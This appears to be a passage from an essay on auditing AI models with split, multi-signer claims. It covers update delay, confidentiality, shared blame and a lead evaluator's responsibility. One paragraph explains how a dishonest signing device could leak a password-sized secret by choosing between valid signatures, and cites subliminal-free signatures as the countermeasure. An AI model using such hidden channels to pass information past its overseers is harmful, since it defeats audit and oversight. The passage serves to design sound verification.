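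Delay is a stronger objection. If an audit takes four months and the developer updates the model every month, the report is out of date before anyone signs it. Dividing the claims helps because some go out of date faster than others. A chip can hash the new weights automatically at every update, while an evaluator has to repeat the slower work of testing the model's abilities only after a substantial change. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose continuous automatic checks, with deeper reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Somebody still has to decide which changes are substantial, and the developer will usually want as few as possible to count.

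Each extra signer is another person or machine that could leak a secret. For arms inspections, *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) distinguishes the host's need for confidence that no sensitive information will escape from the inspector's need for confidence that the result is true. The six-claim design somewhat reduces the conflict between these needs, because most signers need to see very little. The log's operator and its witness can work with hashes alone. The second evaluator needs the transcripts but not the weights. Only the lead evaluator needs close access to the model, and she can work at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

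A dishonest device could hide messages in its signatures. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same file, so the device could choose between two of them to send a 0 or a 1. By signing a million transcript entries, it could leak a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is far too little for a large model's weights but plenty for a password. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed signatures that provably cannot carry such messages, with treaty verification as one use.

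### When several people sign and nobody answers

The most serious objection is that every signer can blame somebody else. Suppose that after the hacking test, the developer connects the released model to a tool that runs code on other people's computers. The weights have not changed, so the hashes still match. The test ran, the log is complete, the scores are right, and the evaluator's judgement was reasonable for the model without the tool. Every signed claim is true, but the released product is dangerous, and no signer promised to check for new tools.

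Splitting a report into different claims for different signers can leave gaps between the claims. Simmons's chain of devices does not have this weakness, because all three devices vouch for the same readings.

Shared blame can also make each signer less careful. Suppose a false report would cost its signers $6 million in total, and careful work by any one of them costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a false report by ten percentage points. A signer who bore the whole loss would save $600,000 on average by doing the work, which is more than the work costs. If six signers shared the loss equally, each would save only $100,000 and would be better off financially not doing it.

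The remedy is to make each signer bear the full consequences of an error in their own claim, and to make one person responsible for the claims as a whole. Brundage and colleagues give this job to a lead auditor, who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility at AAL-2 and above. In the example, the lead evaluator would also sign a statement that the six claims together cover the product the developer is about to release. She would have to ask about tools, filters and standing instructions before signing it. She would also need to check that the other signers were competent and independent, but she would not have to redo their work.

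Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. If the evaluator's report stated that the model had no tool for running code on other computers, the report would lapse when the developer added one. A regulator would then know that the developer was responsible for releasing an unevaluated product. This arrangement still needs a law or contract that penalizes false statements, and few AI laws do that for anyone except the developer.
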